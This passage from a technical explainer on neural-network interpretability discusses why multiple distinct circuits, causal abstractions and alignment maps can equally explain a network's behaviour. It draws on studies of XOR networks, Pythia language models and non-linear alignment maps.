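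They tested each circuit with everything outside it removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to describe its neurons as logic gates. A description was *consistent* if running each neuron and then translating its activation into true or false gave the same result as translating its inputs and then applying the gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

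One neuron can fit several descriptions. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b), so its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Some of the 45,543 descriptions may therefore be different ways of rounding the same numbers, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection. The totals probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, but the tests still give no reason to prefer one description.

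Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its intermediate values. One algorithm for XOR is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". On the input (1, 1), "a and b" is true, so the output is false. If we replace that value with the one it has on the input (1, 0), the algorithm's output becomes true. If certain neurons carry the value of "a and b", copying their activations from the (1, 0) run into the (1, 1) run should change the network's output in the same way. This is an *interchange intervention*, and its accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

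When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

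Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B, so both pass an ordinary faithfulness test. They are also the same size, so neither is simpler. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit without A predicts 0. The circuit without B fails the same test on B, so only the circuit with both units passes both tests.

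### Alternative circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large models. Several studies from 2026 have looked for the same problem in language models, with mixed results.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C", and the researchers changed only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the token groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so differences between circuits do not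 necessarily show that the model handles rare and common tokens differently.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits and that a difference in structure isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism. Their tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules in all six models where ablation had confirmed separate mechanisms.

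By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits for one behaviour therefore have to test whether each can replace the other.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of individual neurons in three small language models. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model favour the intermediate answer, here "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. (He judged this by the models' token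 scores and didn't check what they would go on to write.)

The neurons' effects roughly added up, so these subsets need not be separate mechanisms. If changing the answer takes a total effect of 4 and each of 12 neurons contributes 1, any four are enough. Alternative subsets were also more common when the model was less confident in its answer, which fits this explanation, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

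### Translations that fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiment, each step of an algorithm had to match its own group of neurons. That requirement is too strict if networks store concepts as directions across many neurons. Researchers therefore often use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap values in those coordinates and convert the result back. If the network then produces the output the algorithm would, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

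Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
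- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how such a map can exist. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the map can use them to look up the values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can select activations that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's steps, so the network doesn't have to. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

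Their experiments show that training can find such maps, at least on limited data. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer represented whether each pair matched. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of a variable depends on which maps the analyst allows. A complex enough map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

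The other task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, where the right answer is the recipient's name. Only the two larger Pythia models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

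The map no longer worked well when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. One algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited sample.

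### Deciding which differences matter

One response is to compare mappings over parts of a network as well as the whole. Clancy's nested inouts allow this, and the two skull networks have the same mapping at the largest size but different mappings at smaller ones. The analyst then needs a rule for which differences to ignore, because rescaling a neuron also changes the mapping in a frame that ends at its activation, though not in one that includes the output weight. A sensible rule would ignore the order of neurons, any rescaling that the next weights undo, and rotations where no nonlinearity intervenes. The skull networks would probably still count as different under that rule.

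Researchers can also restrict the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the sentence task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

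*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the analyst is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Comparison with untrained networks, which helps to test descriptions of neurons, is also useful for testing maps of any kind.

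New inputs provide another test. Unfamiliar names, for example, showed that one map had only fitted its training sentences. But new inputs are of little use for the skull networks, whose outputs match across the whole picture. We can find the difference only by looking inside those networks or changing them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as the gap between representations that are equivalent when we only observe the outputs and those that remain equivalent when we intervene.

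Changing a network's weights shows how it would behave if altered, which is relevant to further training and editing. Kumar and colleagues argue that learning is easier when nearby weight settings preserve a picture's regularities. Weight changes matter less to someone who only wants to know what the finished network draws.

Finally, analysts can accept several descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities and make identical predictions. An explanation that predicts and controls a network may be good enough even if it has rivals. This works as long as the rivals make the same predictions about everything the analyst plans to do. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B give the same outputs on every ordinary input.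 An engineer who trusted the first would expect removing A to disable the behaviour, but B would still produce it.
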